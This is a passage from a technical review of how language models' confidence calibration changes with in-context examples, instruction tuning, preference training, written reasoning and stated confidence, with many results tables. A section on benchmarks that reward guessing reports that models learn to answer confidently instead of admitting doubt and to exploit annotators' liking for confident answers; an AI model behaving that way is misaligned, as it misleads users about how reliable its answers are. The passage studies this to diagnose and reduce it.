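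Eight different reviews still worked much better than eight copies of one review, with accuracy 13 points higher and an ECE of 0.064 instead of 0.111. Zhang and colleagues conclude that variety helps the model learn the task. But the improvement could also come from seeing both labels, since eight different reviews nearly always include both and eight copies of one review include only one. A prompt with four copies of a positive review and four of a negative one would separate these two effects. The experiment also covers only one model and one task.

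### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In-context learning is a model's use of examples in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues cite a theory by Xie and colleagues (2021) that explains it as implicit Bayesian inference. According to this theory, training gives a model a set of possible tasks with a prior probability for each, and the examples shift probability towards the tasks that fit them. Surprise Calibration, the method by Tan and colleagues, relies on the same idea.

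A simplified case shows what this would mean for calibration. Suppose a model gives equal prior probability to two kinds of document. In an answer key, 95% of the labels fit their reviews. In a file of random labels, 50% do. Each example with a fitting label is 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 times as likely in an answer key, so k such examples multiply the odds of an answer key by 1.9 to the power k. If q is the resulting probability of an answer key, the model's confidence in the fitting label for the next review is

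confidence = 0.95 × q + 0.50 × (1 − q)

| Fitting examples | Probability of an answer key | Confidence | Accuracy on a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The fitting label always has the highest probability, so the model always chooses it. On a benchmark, where the labels come from an answer key, the model is right 95% of the time. It would be calibrated over an equal mixture of files labeled from an answer key and files labeled at random, but on the benchmark alone it is underconfident until the examples have almost ruled out random labels.

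With one or more examples in the prompt, LLaMA-30B shows a similar pattern on SST-2. Its accuracy is high, and its calibration error, which is mostly underconfidence, shrinks as examples are added. The simplified case does not reproduce the model's low accuracy without examples or explain its persistent calibration error on CB. A version with more possible tasks could account for the low zero-shot accuracy, since a model may choose the wrong label when it has no examples to identify the task.

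Several results are hard to reconcile with the simple form of the theory. If the examples are independent, their order carries no information, yet it strongly affected GPT-3's answers in tests by Zhao and colleagues. An exact copy of an example should add almost nothing, but seven extra copies raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy by 8 points. Zhang and colleagues also cite Raventós and colleagues (2023), who reported that in-context learning stopped being Bayesian in regression, the prediction of numbers, when models had trained on a varied enough set of tasks.

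A defender of the theory could reply that order and repetition carry information about real documents. Later parts of a text often predict the next words better than earlier parts, and a page that repeats the same review eight times is unusual. A Bayesian model with a suitable prior could respond to both. But nobody can observe a language model's prior directly, and if researchers can choose the prior after seeing the results, the theory makes few firm predictions about calibration.

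### GPT-3 with up to 64 examples

Using more than eight examples might have removed the remaining errors. In *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) tested up to 64 examples with code-davinci-002, a later GPT-3 model. The model answered factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with no passages to consult or options to choose from. A written answer usually has several tokens, so they used the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities as its confidence. The last column shows A(1 − A), the Brier score the model would have had if it had given every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, A.

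| Examples | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.117 | 0.208 | 0.233 |
| 4 | 0.383 | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.236 |
| 8 | 0.388 | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.237 |
| 16 | 0.405 | 0.189 | 0.233 | 0.241 |
| 64 | 0.428 | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.245 |

ECE rose and then fell here too, but it peaked at eight examples, the number at which LLaMA-30B had its lowest ECE on SST-2. The error was also mostly in the opposite direction, since Si and colleagues attribute most of it to overconfidence. They conclude that more examples improve accuracy but not necessarily calibration, noting that the model was better calibrated with two examples than with 64.

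The 64-example prompt's Brier score is 0.013 higher than the two-example prompt's, but this overstates how much worse it was, because nearly all of the difference comes from the higher uncertainty term. Compared with a constant confidence, the model's confidences improve the score by 0.025 with two examples and by 0.024 with 64. With eight examples they make it 0.018 worse, so the model would have done better by giving every answer a confidence of 39%.

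Si and colleagues give one result for each number of examples, without a margin of error. Since the choice of examples can change a model's behaviour considerably, the peak at eight may partly reflect the particular examples in that prompt. They measure confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which probably adds to the overconfidence. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.41, but the geometric mean is 0.74. They also counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly, so a correct answer worded differently would count as an overconfident mistake.

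Si and colleagues also tested prompts whose examples came from a different set of questions. On TriviaQA, examples from Natural Questions gave an accuracy of 73.0% and an ECE of 0.016, while examples from TriviaQA itself gave 73.8% and 0.038. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several steps, ECE was 0.241 with examples from the other set and 0.250 with its own. The source of the examples made little difference to calibration. This fits their suggestion elsewhere in the paper that examples mainly specify the task and do less to show the model what kind of input to expect. All three sets ask for a short factual answer, so examples from any of them specify much the same task.

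### Newer models and better-chosen examples

Later results also show accuracy rising with more examples while calibration improves little or not at all. Cheng and colleagues tested five Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models with 0, 3 and 10 examples on five classification tasks. They report F1, a score similar to accuracy but better suited to categories of unequal size.

| Model | F1 with 0, 3 and 10 examples | ECE with 0, 3 and 10 examples |
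|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.37, 0.54, 0.46 | 0.35, 0.36, 0.46 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.48, 0.61, 0.58 | 0.35, 0.32, 0.36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.60, 0.72, 0.74 | 0.16, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.52, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71, 0.78, 0.80 | 0.17, 0.15, 0.19 |

All five models had a higher F1 and a higher ECE with ten examples than with none. Three of the increases in ECE are only 0.01 or 0.02, so it is safer to conclude that ten examples did not reduce calibration error. Where these models were overconfident, their confidence must therefore have risen about as much as their accuracy.

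Dhar and colleagues found that calibration in more recent models improved slightly with more examples. Averaged over three openly available models and eight tasks, smooth ECE fell from 19.0% with 3 to 10 examples to 18.1% with 5 to 15. Results on individual tasks were less regular. On When2Call, which tests whether a model uses external tools at the right times, ECE rose with more examples although accuracy was stable. On WikiToxic, a set of online comments, ECE fluctuated at the higher numbers of examples.

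Choosing better examples had a larger effect than adding more. Dhar and colleagues compared random examples with ones similar to the test question. To find similar ones, they used a separate model to turn each text into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, and took the training texts with the closest embeddings. These are the average ECEs before any correction:

| Model | Random examples | Similar examples |
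|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 25.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2% | 8.3% |

The averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model available only through an interface, cover four tasks, and the others cover eight. ECE fell for every model, but much of the fall may come from accuracy and not from more cautious confidence. The results for Phi-4-mini-instruct on each task make this easier to see:

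| Task | Possible answers | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, similar | ECE, random | ECE, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massive Intent | 60 | 58.5% | 83.0% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
| MetaTool | 47 | 61.8% | 84.4% | 23.0% | 9.4% |
| WildGuard | 15 | 26.4% | 55.2% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 69.7% | 70.6% | 21.8% | 18.3% |
| MedQA | 4 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 21.8% | 17.3% |
| When2Call | 3 | 52.6% | 53.3% | 36.4% | 33.1% |
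| WikiToxic | 2 | 72.6% | 78.4% | 19.9% | 15.9% |
| Amazon Counterfactual | 2 | 78.0% | 76.6% | 15.3% | 17.1% |

The three tasks with the most possible answers have by far the largest gains in accuracy and the largest falls in ECE. Random examples leave out most of the possible answers, whereas similar examples are much more likely to include the right answer, which the model may only have to copy. This also helps explain why Si and colleagues saw so little effect from borrowed examples, since short factual answers do not come from a list of labels that the examples could leave out.

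Averaged over the eight tasks, accuracy was 59.0% with random examples and 69.8% with similar ones. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that calculation, confidence rose from 84.7% to 88.1%, about 3 points, while accuracy rose by about 11. But on CommonsenseQA and When2Call, accuracy rose by less than a point and ECE fell by more than three, so the similar examples seem to have lowered the model's confidence there.

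The exception is Amazon Counterfactual, where the task is to decide whether a product review describes something that did not happen, as in "I wish I had loved this". Similar examples raised ECE for Phi-4-mini-instruct, Gemma (from 14.2% to 18.9%) and Gemini (from 7.8% to 9.3%), but not for Qwen. Two reviews with similar subjects and wording can need different labels, because the label depends on a small grammatical difference. On such a task, similar examples may make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

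## The effect of instruction tuning and preference training

Chat assistants are base models that have gone through instruction tuning and usually preference training. In most tests with multiple-choice questions, preference training raised a model's confidence more than its accuracy. Examples in the prompt correct this overconfidence less than they correct a base model's errors.

The best-known case is GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's calibration on part of MMLU before and after further training that included RLHF. Confidence almost matched accuracy before this training, with an ECE of 0.007, but the ECE rose to 0.074 afterwards. OpenAI's charts cover the probabilities of all four answer options. If the ECEs do too, and all the error comes from the model giving too much probability to its top answer and too little to the others, the ECE after training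 would be about 0.15 for top answers alone.

The added confidence did not reflect better answers, since the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions OpenAI tested. OpenAI did not disclose its training method, so the comparison can't show which stage of training caused the change.

### Why a reward raises confidence

Next-token training penalises wrong probabilities, so it favours calibration. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the answers the model gives. If a calibrated model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two answers and picks between them at random with those probabilities, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it always gives the more likely answer, it is right 70% of the time. A reward of 1 for each right answer therefore pushes the probability of the more likely answer towards 1, although that answer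 will still be wrong 30% of the time.

Developers usually limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. With the standard penalty, the best possible result for the model is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the average reward for the answer and β is the weight of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, aims at a result of the same form.

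In the example, the average rewards of the two answers are 0.7 and 0.3. If β is 1/3, training multiplies the odds of the more likely answer by e^(0.4 × 3) = 3.3, and its probability rises from 0.70 to 0.89. The table repeats this calculation for other starting values. The last column shows the result of dividing the trained model's scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities.

| Confidence before training, and share right | Confidence after training | After dividing the scores by 2.5 |
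|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The trained model is overconfident at every confidence level, but it still ranks its answers in the right order, so adjusting its confidence with a single number can correct most of the error. Real training follows this pattern less closely because rewards depend on tone, length and helpfulness as well as correctness, and training usually stops before it reaches the optimum.

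### One temperature for all tasks

Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in a brief experiment with a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its confidence looked very poorly calibrated, but dividing its scores by 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. This divisor is called the temperature, and a value above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing the top answer. They did not find the miscalibration surprising, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward. They also warned that more intensive training might distort confidence in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

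A later test on a different model was less favourable. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, by He, Cui and colleagues, applied the same temperature to Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's chat model. ECE fell in 42 of the 57 MMLU subjects but rose in the other 15. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| MMLU subject | ECE before | ECE with a temperature of 2.5 |
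|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios | 37.3 | 19.3 |
| Virology | 34.9 | 12.6 |
| Professional law | 31.3 | 7.7 |
| Jurisprudence | 7.2 | 23.5 |
| Marketing | 6.5 | 17.8 |
| High school government and politics | 5.1 | 14.6 |

ECE rose in all 11 subjects where it had been below 10 points. Since a temperature of 2.5 can only lower confidence in the top answer, the model must have become underconfident in those subjects. The right temperature also varied between tasks. When He, Cui and colleagues chose one for each task to bring the chat model's probabilities close to those of its base model, the values ranged from 1.25 for a set of elementary science questions to 3.62 for detecting toxic comments. A temperature of 2.5 is therefore a reasonable first guess for a model known to be overconfident, but it does not replace checking calibration on the specific task.

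### Which stage of training causes the overconfidence

Instruction tuning normally uses the same loss as base training, so in theory it should harm calibration less than preference training does. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning only, and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. They measured confidence as the share of sampled answers that had the same meaning. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

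He, Cui and colleagues saw the same pattern in closely related Mistral models on MMLU, using no examples and reading confidence from the option letters. Instruction tuning left the model's confidence unchanged, and DPO raised it sharply. But in a model built on Llama 7B, confidence rose during instruction tuning and again during reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning can thus preserve calibration, but does not always. Both models' training data consisted of free-form responses and preferences between them, and had little to do with the knowledge that MMLU tests.

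To find the cause, the researchers trained Llama 7B on a trivial task in which the question names a word and the model has to pick the option containing it. Ordinary training teaches the answer format and the choice of letter together, so they separated the two. Some versions learned only the format (answering "(A)" instead of "It's (A)"), some learned only which letter to choose, and some learned both. They then measured calibration on MMLU, which none of the versions had trained on.

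| Training on the word task | Accuracy on the word task | Calibration on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70.3% | – |
| Instruction tuning, format only | 63.5% | Close to the base model with examples |
| Instruction tuning, choice only | 100% | Overconfident |
| Instruction tuning, both | 100% | Overconfident |
| DPO, format only | 95.8% | Close to the base model with examples |
| DPO, choice only | 100% | Most overconfident |
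| DPO, both | 99.95% | Overconfident |

Training the model to choose letters on a word-matching task made it overconfident about law and medicine. This happened even with instruction tuning, whose loss favours calibration, though only on the kind of text used in training. It probably happened because the trained model was always right on the word task, so near-certainty gave it the lowest loss there, and the near-certainty carried over to questions that it often got wrong.

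DPO on format alone was the only method that taught the model the word task and kept its calibration on MMLU. He, Cui and colleagues call these methods a proof of concept because the format and content of an open-ended response are hard to separate. In ordinary preference data, the better response often differs from the worse one in both format and content.

A model can become more confident without becoming worse calibrated. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images, including LLaVA and Qwen-VL, before and after fine-tuning. Average confidence rose, as it does in text models, and so did accuracy. Calibration worsened on some datasets but improved on more. Higher confidence helps calibration when the model was underconfident or when its accuracy rises at least as much.

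### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

A model that has just read a multiple-choice question can be uncertain about which option is right. It can also be uncertain about how to reply, since it might give a letter, repeat an option or start with "Let's think step by step". He, Cui and colleagues call these answer uncertainty and format uncertainty, and write the probability of a letter as a product:

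P(letter) = P(letter, given that the reply starts with a letter) × P(reply starts with a letter)

Suppose a base model would choose B 80% of the time if it had to give a letter, but starts its answer with a letter only 40% of the time. B then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If five examples in the prompt raise the chance of starting with a letter to 98% and leave the 80% unchanged, the probability of B becomes 0.78. The model's measured confidence more than doubles, although its choice among the options is no more certain.

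Without examples in the prompt, Llama and Llama 2 base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters gave the answer letters a low total probability on MMLU and were underconfident. Adding five examples moved probability onto the letters and clearly lowered ECE. The examples made much less difference when the prompt ended with an opening parenthesis, which made a letter the obvious continuation.

The size of the improvement depends on how the researchers measured confidence. They used the answer letter's probability among all tokens, without rescaling the probabilities of the four letters to sum to one. In the invented case, rescaling would have turned 0.32 into 0.80 and removed the format uncertainty without any examples. This helps explain why studies disagree about zero-shot calibration in base models. Studies that don't rescale will find a large error and a large benefit from examples, while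 those that do may find little of either.

Tuned models usually have little format uncertainty on such questions, because they have been trained to answer with a letter. Their error lies mostly in the first factor. A tuned version of the invented model might start with a letter with probability 0.98 even without examples, while the share of B among the letters has risen from 0.80 to 0.97. Examples that affect only the format can then raise the probability of answering B from 0.95 to at most 0.97, which makes the overconfidence slightly worse.

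### Whether examples repair a tuned model's confidence

He, Cui and colleagues tested Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat, tuned versions of the Llama models, on seven tasks with no examples and with five. Averaged over the tasks, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. At the largest sizes, the tuned models were no longer clearly more accurate than the base models, but they were still worse calibrated. Examples changed the format of the tuned models' replies but had only a marginal effect on their calibration. Without examples, a tuned model had a lower ECE than its base model on some tasks because the base model was very underconfident, but this advantage could disappear when both models were given examples.

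These tests used plain text, whereas people normally use tuned models through a chat format that marks which words are the user's and which are the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ask whether tuned models are miscalibrated in general or only when they follow the chat format. They say all earlier work tested tuned models only in that format, but He, Cui and colleagues tested them in plain text and found them overconfident there too, so the chat format can't be the whole cause.

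Examples had a larger effect in the chat format. Without them, tuned models were underconfident when the options had plain letters and overconfident when the letters were in parentheses. Examples reduced both errors, as they do in base models, but ECE fell only to about the level of the plain-text prompts, where the models were still overconfident. The underconfidence probably arose because a chat model may begin its reply with a word such as "Sure" instead of a letter. Examples can correct that part of the error without removing the remaining overconfidence.

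Zhang and colleagues also compared base and tuned models, and concluded that Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat were more accurate but less calibrated than their base models. They report the largest differences on reasoning tasks and for Vicuna. Their detailed results for text classification are more mixed. The first number in each cell is for no examples and the second for eight:

| Task | Measure | Llama 2 7B (base) | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Vicuna 7B |
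|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | ECE | 0.102, 0.053 | 0.164, 0.127 | 0.063, 0.109 |
| | Accuracy | 0.573, 0.868 | 0.793, 0.843 | 0.740, 0.832 |
| CB | ECE | 0.125, 0.222 | 0.287, 0.170 | 0.051, 0.181 |
| | Accuracy | 0.339, 0.575 | 0.375, 0.677 | 0.571, 0.648 |
| RTE | ECE | 0.044, 0.083 | 0.165, 0.172 | 0.234, 0.052 |
| | Accuracy | 0.682, 0.685 | 0.729, 0.731 | 0.610, 0.770 |
| SST-2 | ECE | 0.018, 0.040 | 0.039, 0.037 | 0.041, 0.021 |
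| | Accuracy | 0.530, 0.925 | 0.867, 0.952 | 0.893, 0.968 |

The tuned models had a higher ECE than the base model in six of the eight comparisons without examples, but in only three with eight examples. On SST-2 with a single example, the tuned models were much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.033 for Llama 2-Chat and 0.032 for Vicuna, compared with 0.180 for the base model. If the base model was underconfident on film reviews, as LLaMA-30B mostly was, training that raises confidence would help on this task.

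Examples had an inconsistent effect on the tuned models' calibration. For Vicuna, ECE fell from 0.234 to 0.052 on RTE, where accuracy rose by 16 points, but ECE rose on AGNews even though accuracy rose by 9 points. For Llama 2-Chat, ECE fell on CB and AGNews and hardly changed on the other two tasks. The CB results are weak evidence because the test set is so small.

Other comparisons of tuned models found similar results. In tests by Cheng and colleagues and by Dhar and colleagues, adding examples lowered ECE slightly or not at all, and choosing examples similar to the question helped most where it also raised accuracy. Examples can therefore narrow a tuned model's calibration gap by making more of its answers correct, but they seldom lower its confidence.

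### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the way developers test models encourages them to give confident answers when they should express doubt. They argue that after base training, a model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will produce some false ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that this should happen even under ideal conditions if the model predicts text well. Further training could teach the model to reply "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of doubt. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model optimised for such tests should always guess.

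*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and the science test GPQA among the benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want to change how such established benchmarks are scored instead of adding new tests for false statements, because developers compete on the established ones.

Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same work, proposes one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and a negative score for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess with probability p of being right earns

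p − k(1 − p)

on average. This is positive only if p is above k/(1 + k). The model should therefore answer only above 50% confidence if a mistake costs one point, and only above 90% if it costs nine. A test with one fixed penalty checks only whether the model's confidence is on the right side of one threshold, so it could not distinguish a confidence of 0.91 from 0.99 when the threshold is 0.90.

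Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical, and it explains guessing better than overconfident probabilities. A test that scores only the top answer gives a right answer the same point at 40% confidence as at 99%, so it does not directly encourage higher confidence. Such scores do encourage it when developers use them to reward answers sampled from the model's probabilities, as in the example where always giving the likelier answer raised the share of right answers from 58% to 70%.

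Experiments by He, Cui and colleagues suggest a further objection. Their models became more confident on MMLU after training on preferences between free-form responses, with no exam scores involved. A defender of the argument could reply that the people who judge responses also penalise doubt, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that models learn to exploit this. If so, new scoring rules for benchmarks would not be enough unless developers also changed the preference data. Even judges who don't favour confident answers could cause the problem, because any reward that is higher for right answers encourages models to concentrate probability on the most likely answer.

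### Training that preserves calibration

Developers can limit the loss of calibration from tuning in several ways. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) links poor calibration after fine-tuning to what a model already knew, and proposes a method that corrects for this during training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence after training, without changing the tuned model's weights. This only works if the base model is available and well calibrated on the task.

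A reward can also include a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model reports a confidence c with each answer, and its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between c and that result. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence c equals the probability p that its answer is correct, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence. The expected reward also includes the term p², which grows with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. The reward applies to a confidence the model reports separately from its answer, and the answer's token probabilities may still be overconfident.

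## Models that reason first or state their confidence in words

In most of the studies so far, the model answered immediately after the question, and researchers used the probability of the answer token as its confidence. Many models now write out their reasoning first, and that probability then no longer measures how sure the model is about the question. Researchers can instead sample several answers and count how many agree, or ask the model to state its confidence, such as "80%". Both methods also work when a company withholds token probabilities.

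### What the answer token measures after written reasoning

When a model answers directly, any doubt between two options shows in the probabilities of their letters. When it reasons first, it usually settles on an option while reasoning. If it has written "Mercury orbits closer to the Sun than Venus, so the answer is", the letter for Mercury is almost certain to come next. If it had written that Venus orbits closer, the letter for Venus would be just as certain. The final probability therefore measures how well the letter fits the reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong.

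The model's uncertainty about the question now lies in which reasoning it will write. To include it, one has to average over all the reasonings r that the model could produce:

P(answer | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

Nobody can list every possible reasoning, but one can sample N of them and average the answer's final probability:

P(answer | question) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ P(answer | question, rᵢ)

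Suppose a model reasons ten times about the same four-option question, with these results:

| Answer the reasoning reaches | Reasonings | Final probability of that answer | Final probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| C | 3 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The average probability of B is (6 × 0.98 + 4 × 0.01)/10 = 0.59, although every run ended with a confidence of at least 0.95. Suppose that on questions like this one B is right 60% of the time, C 30% and A 10%. A user who runs the model once gets the right answer 46% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46), with an average confidence of 0.97. A user who runs it ten times and takes B is right 60% of the time, with a confidence of 0.59.

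### LLaMA-30B with written reasoning

Zhang and colleagues measured the model's confidence in the final token after a single chain of reasoning. They tested LLaMA-30B on four sets of questions, using examples that each contained a question, a written explanation and an answer.

| Task | Measure | 0 examples | 1 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | ECE | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.253 | 0.289 |
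| | Accuracy | 0.356 | 0.589 | 0.675 | 0.653 |
| OpenBookQA | ECE | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
| | Accuracy | 0.386 | 0.561 | 0.644 | 0.662 |
| StrategyQA | ECE | 0.204 | 0.154 | 0.172 | 0.152 |
| | Accuracy | 0.450 | 0.619 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| World Tree | ECE | 0.112 | 0.211 | 0.185 | – |
| | Accuracy | 0.534 | 0.570 | 0.680 | – |

On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, accuracy rose from 0.356 without examples to 0.653 with eight, and ECE rose from 0.048 to 0.289. That ECE is close to 0.347, the most that overconfidence could contribute with 34.7% of the answers wrong. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 0.94. The result for eight examples is unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.140 across the ten repetitions, but four examples gave almost the same ECE (0.283) with a standard deviation of 0.045.

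In one example, the models had to choose what a curious person who is blind and paralysed would do, and the right option was "analyse". LLaMA-30B wrote that such a person could not hear the news because they were blind, but could go somewhere to see things. It then chose "go somewhere" with a probability of 0.97. LLaMA-7B gave the same wrong answer with a probability of 0.50. Zhang and colleagues found more generally that larger models and longer prompts produced more wrong answers with high confidence.

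The table doesn't show how much of the miscalibration came from the reasoning. The prompts contained reasoning only inside the examples, so adding the first example also introduced reasoning. Separating the two effects would also require a prompt with the same examples but no explanations, and a prompt without examples that asks for reasoning. ECE fell on StrategyQA, contrary to the overall pattern, but zero-shot accuracy there was unusually poor, at 0.450 on questions with only two possible answers.

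### Agreement among samples

If the final probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, averaging them gives nearly the same result as counting how many reasonings reach each answer. In the invented example, the average probability for B was 0.59, and the share of reasonings that reached B was 0.60. Counting also works for answers of several words, as long as answers with the same meaning are counted together.

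Estimating confidence from a small number of samples makes a model look more confident than it is. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, its true confidence is 0.50, but one answer will usually appear more often by chance. The more frequent answer has an average share of 0.62 with ten samples and 0.56 with 50.

Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured confidence by agreement among 50 samples, also had their models reason step by step before answering. This comparison is cleaner than the one with LLaMA-30B because the prompt always contained five examples and only the response style in those examples changed. On mathematics problems, the base models were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned first.

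The base models were underconfident, whereas LLaMA-30B was overconfident. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Suppose each sample has a 60% chance of being right and the wrong samples all give different answers. Among 50 samples, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common, so the accuracy of the most common answer is close to 100%, while its share is about 60%. That share is a good estimate of how often a single sample is right, but it underestimates how often the most common answer is right.

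Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with their theory of next-token training. To make the right answer more probable, the model would have to favour it from the first word of its reasoning, before working out which answer is right. Reasoning is useful because it lets the model reach an answer it could not have given immediately, but this also stops training from correcting the model's confidence.

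They tested this explanation by adding a small number of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained these weights to predict, straight after a GSM8K question, which answers the model would give and how often. The models and response styles with the most accurate predictions also had the lowest calibration errors. This correlation supports the explanation, though it comes from one family of models and one dataset. The test requires only the model's own answers, not the correct ones, so it might also help detect poor calibration on questions that nobody has solved.

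When models with further training reasoned first, they were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on a set of mostly competition problems. Preference training tends to raise confidence, and harder problems leave more room for overconfidence. Agreement between samples also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If it has learned a false fact, all 50 samples may repeat it. This may be why the study found no underconfidence on its two sets of factual questions in any style of response.

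The main practical objection is that 50 samples take about 50 times as much computation as one, and Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the use of their measure. They also needed a second language model to group the answers to factual questions by meaning.

### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

Stating a confidence adds only a few tokens to an answer. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to do this. They divided 21 kinds of arithmetic problem further by difficulty, measured how often GPT-3 solved the problems in each group, and used that success rate as the confidence it should learn to state. For example, a training item might contain the question "What is 7 less than 58?", GPT-3's correct answer and the label "44%", because GPT-3 solved 44% of such problems.

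"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition, subtraction and similar problems. It then tested the model on two other sets of questions, one mostly multiplication and division and the other made up of questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". The calibration error here is ECE with equal-count bins.

| Source of confidence | Many right answers: Brier score | Calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier score | Calibration error |
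|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probabilities, no fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| One constant value | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated confidence was much better than token probabilities on questions with many right answers, because token probabilities are split among those answers. Asked for a prime number below 100, a model that is certain that 7 is prime may still give "7" a low probability, because it could equally well have named any of the 24 others. Its stated confidence can be high for whichever prime it names. GPT-3 was also right much more often on these questions than on the training problems, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21%, so to be well calibrated it had to state higher confidences than most of those it had seen in training. It did state higher confidences, but remained underconfident.

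On multiplication and division, stated confidence had the highest calibration error in the table, and its Brier score was no better than a constant's. Lin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it carried over reasonably well to both groups. In a second set of results in their paper, stated confidence had a better Brier score on multiplication and division (0.127) but a worse one on the other group (0.290). Whether it beats a constant therefore depends on the version of the method.

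One version used five levels of confidence instead of percentages. Arbitrary names for the levels, such as "john" and "sam", worked very slightly better than words from "lowest" to "highest". GPT-3 had evidently learned from the training data which success rate went with each label, without relying on the label's ordinary meaning.

### Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

Most users who ask a model for its confidence are using one that has not been fine-tuned in this way. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, tested how well asking such models works on 12 multiple-choice datasets, including eight MMLU subjects. They asked each model for an answer and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and compared the score with token probabilities where available.

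| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | ECE, stated | ECE, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 57.1% | 0.504 | 0.717 | 0.329 | 0.352 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.8% | 0.548 | 0.738 | 0.272 | 0.148 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 55.4% | 0.541 | 0.723 | 0.295 | 0.226 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.1% | 0.515 | – | 0.309 | – |
| Claude 1.3 | 65.5% | 0.644 | – | 0.126 | – |
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 0.650 | – | 0.164 | – |

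Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones far better than stated confidences did. The stated confidences of text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model with instruction tuning, had an AUROC of 0.504, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Those of GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 were better, but still worse than the token probabilities of the much less accurate Llama 2.

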